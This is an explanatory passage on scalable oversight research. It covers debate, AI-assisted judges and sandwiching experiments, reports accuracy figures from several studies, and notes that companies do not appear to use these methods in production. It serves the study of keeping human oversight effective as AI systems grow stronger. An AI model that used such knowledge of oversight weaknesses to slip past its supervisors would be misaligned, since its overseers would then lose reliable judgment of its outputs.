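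One response is to give the judge help from AI. The judge might question an AI assistant, or listen to two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a method called debate. Researchers can't tell whether this help works on questions that nobody can answer, so they test it on questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. They call this kind of experiment sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that a non-expert uses the method to supervise the model, and an expert then evaluates the result. The smaller the remaining gap between non-expert and expert supervision, the better the method works.

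Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. People answered questions from a broad academic exam and questions about long texts that they had little time to read. They did substantially better when they could consult an unreliable chatbot than they or the chatbot did alone. The method was deliberately basic, so the result mainly suggests that such experiments are practical.

Evidence on debate is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered before and after a debate, so the researchers could separate its effect from what the judges already knew. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still often wrong. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. Judgments made with high confidence after a debate were more reliable, so a developer might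 keep only those. When weaker language models were the judges, debate made little difference in most settings, helped in some and lowered accuracy in others.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about using debate to produce training labels. It compares debate with showing the judge only an answer, or an answer and one model's argument for it. It also describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

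Developers don't appear to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also found no research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments AI systems produce when doing research.

Sandwiching also can't directly test these methods on tasks that nobody can judge, which are the reason the methods are necessary, because the experiment requires an expert who can recognize a good output. If a method helps law students judge as well as experienced lawyers, it may also help the lawyers with cases beyond their own ability. But no one could grade those judgments, and a stronger AI might make mistakes that are harder to expose than any in the experiment.
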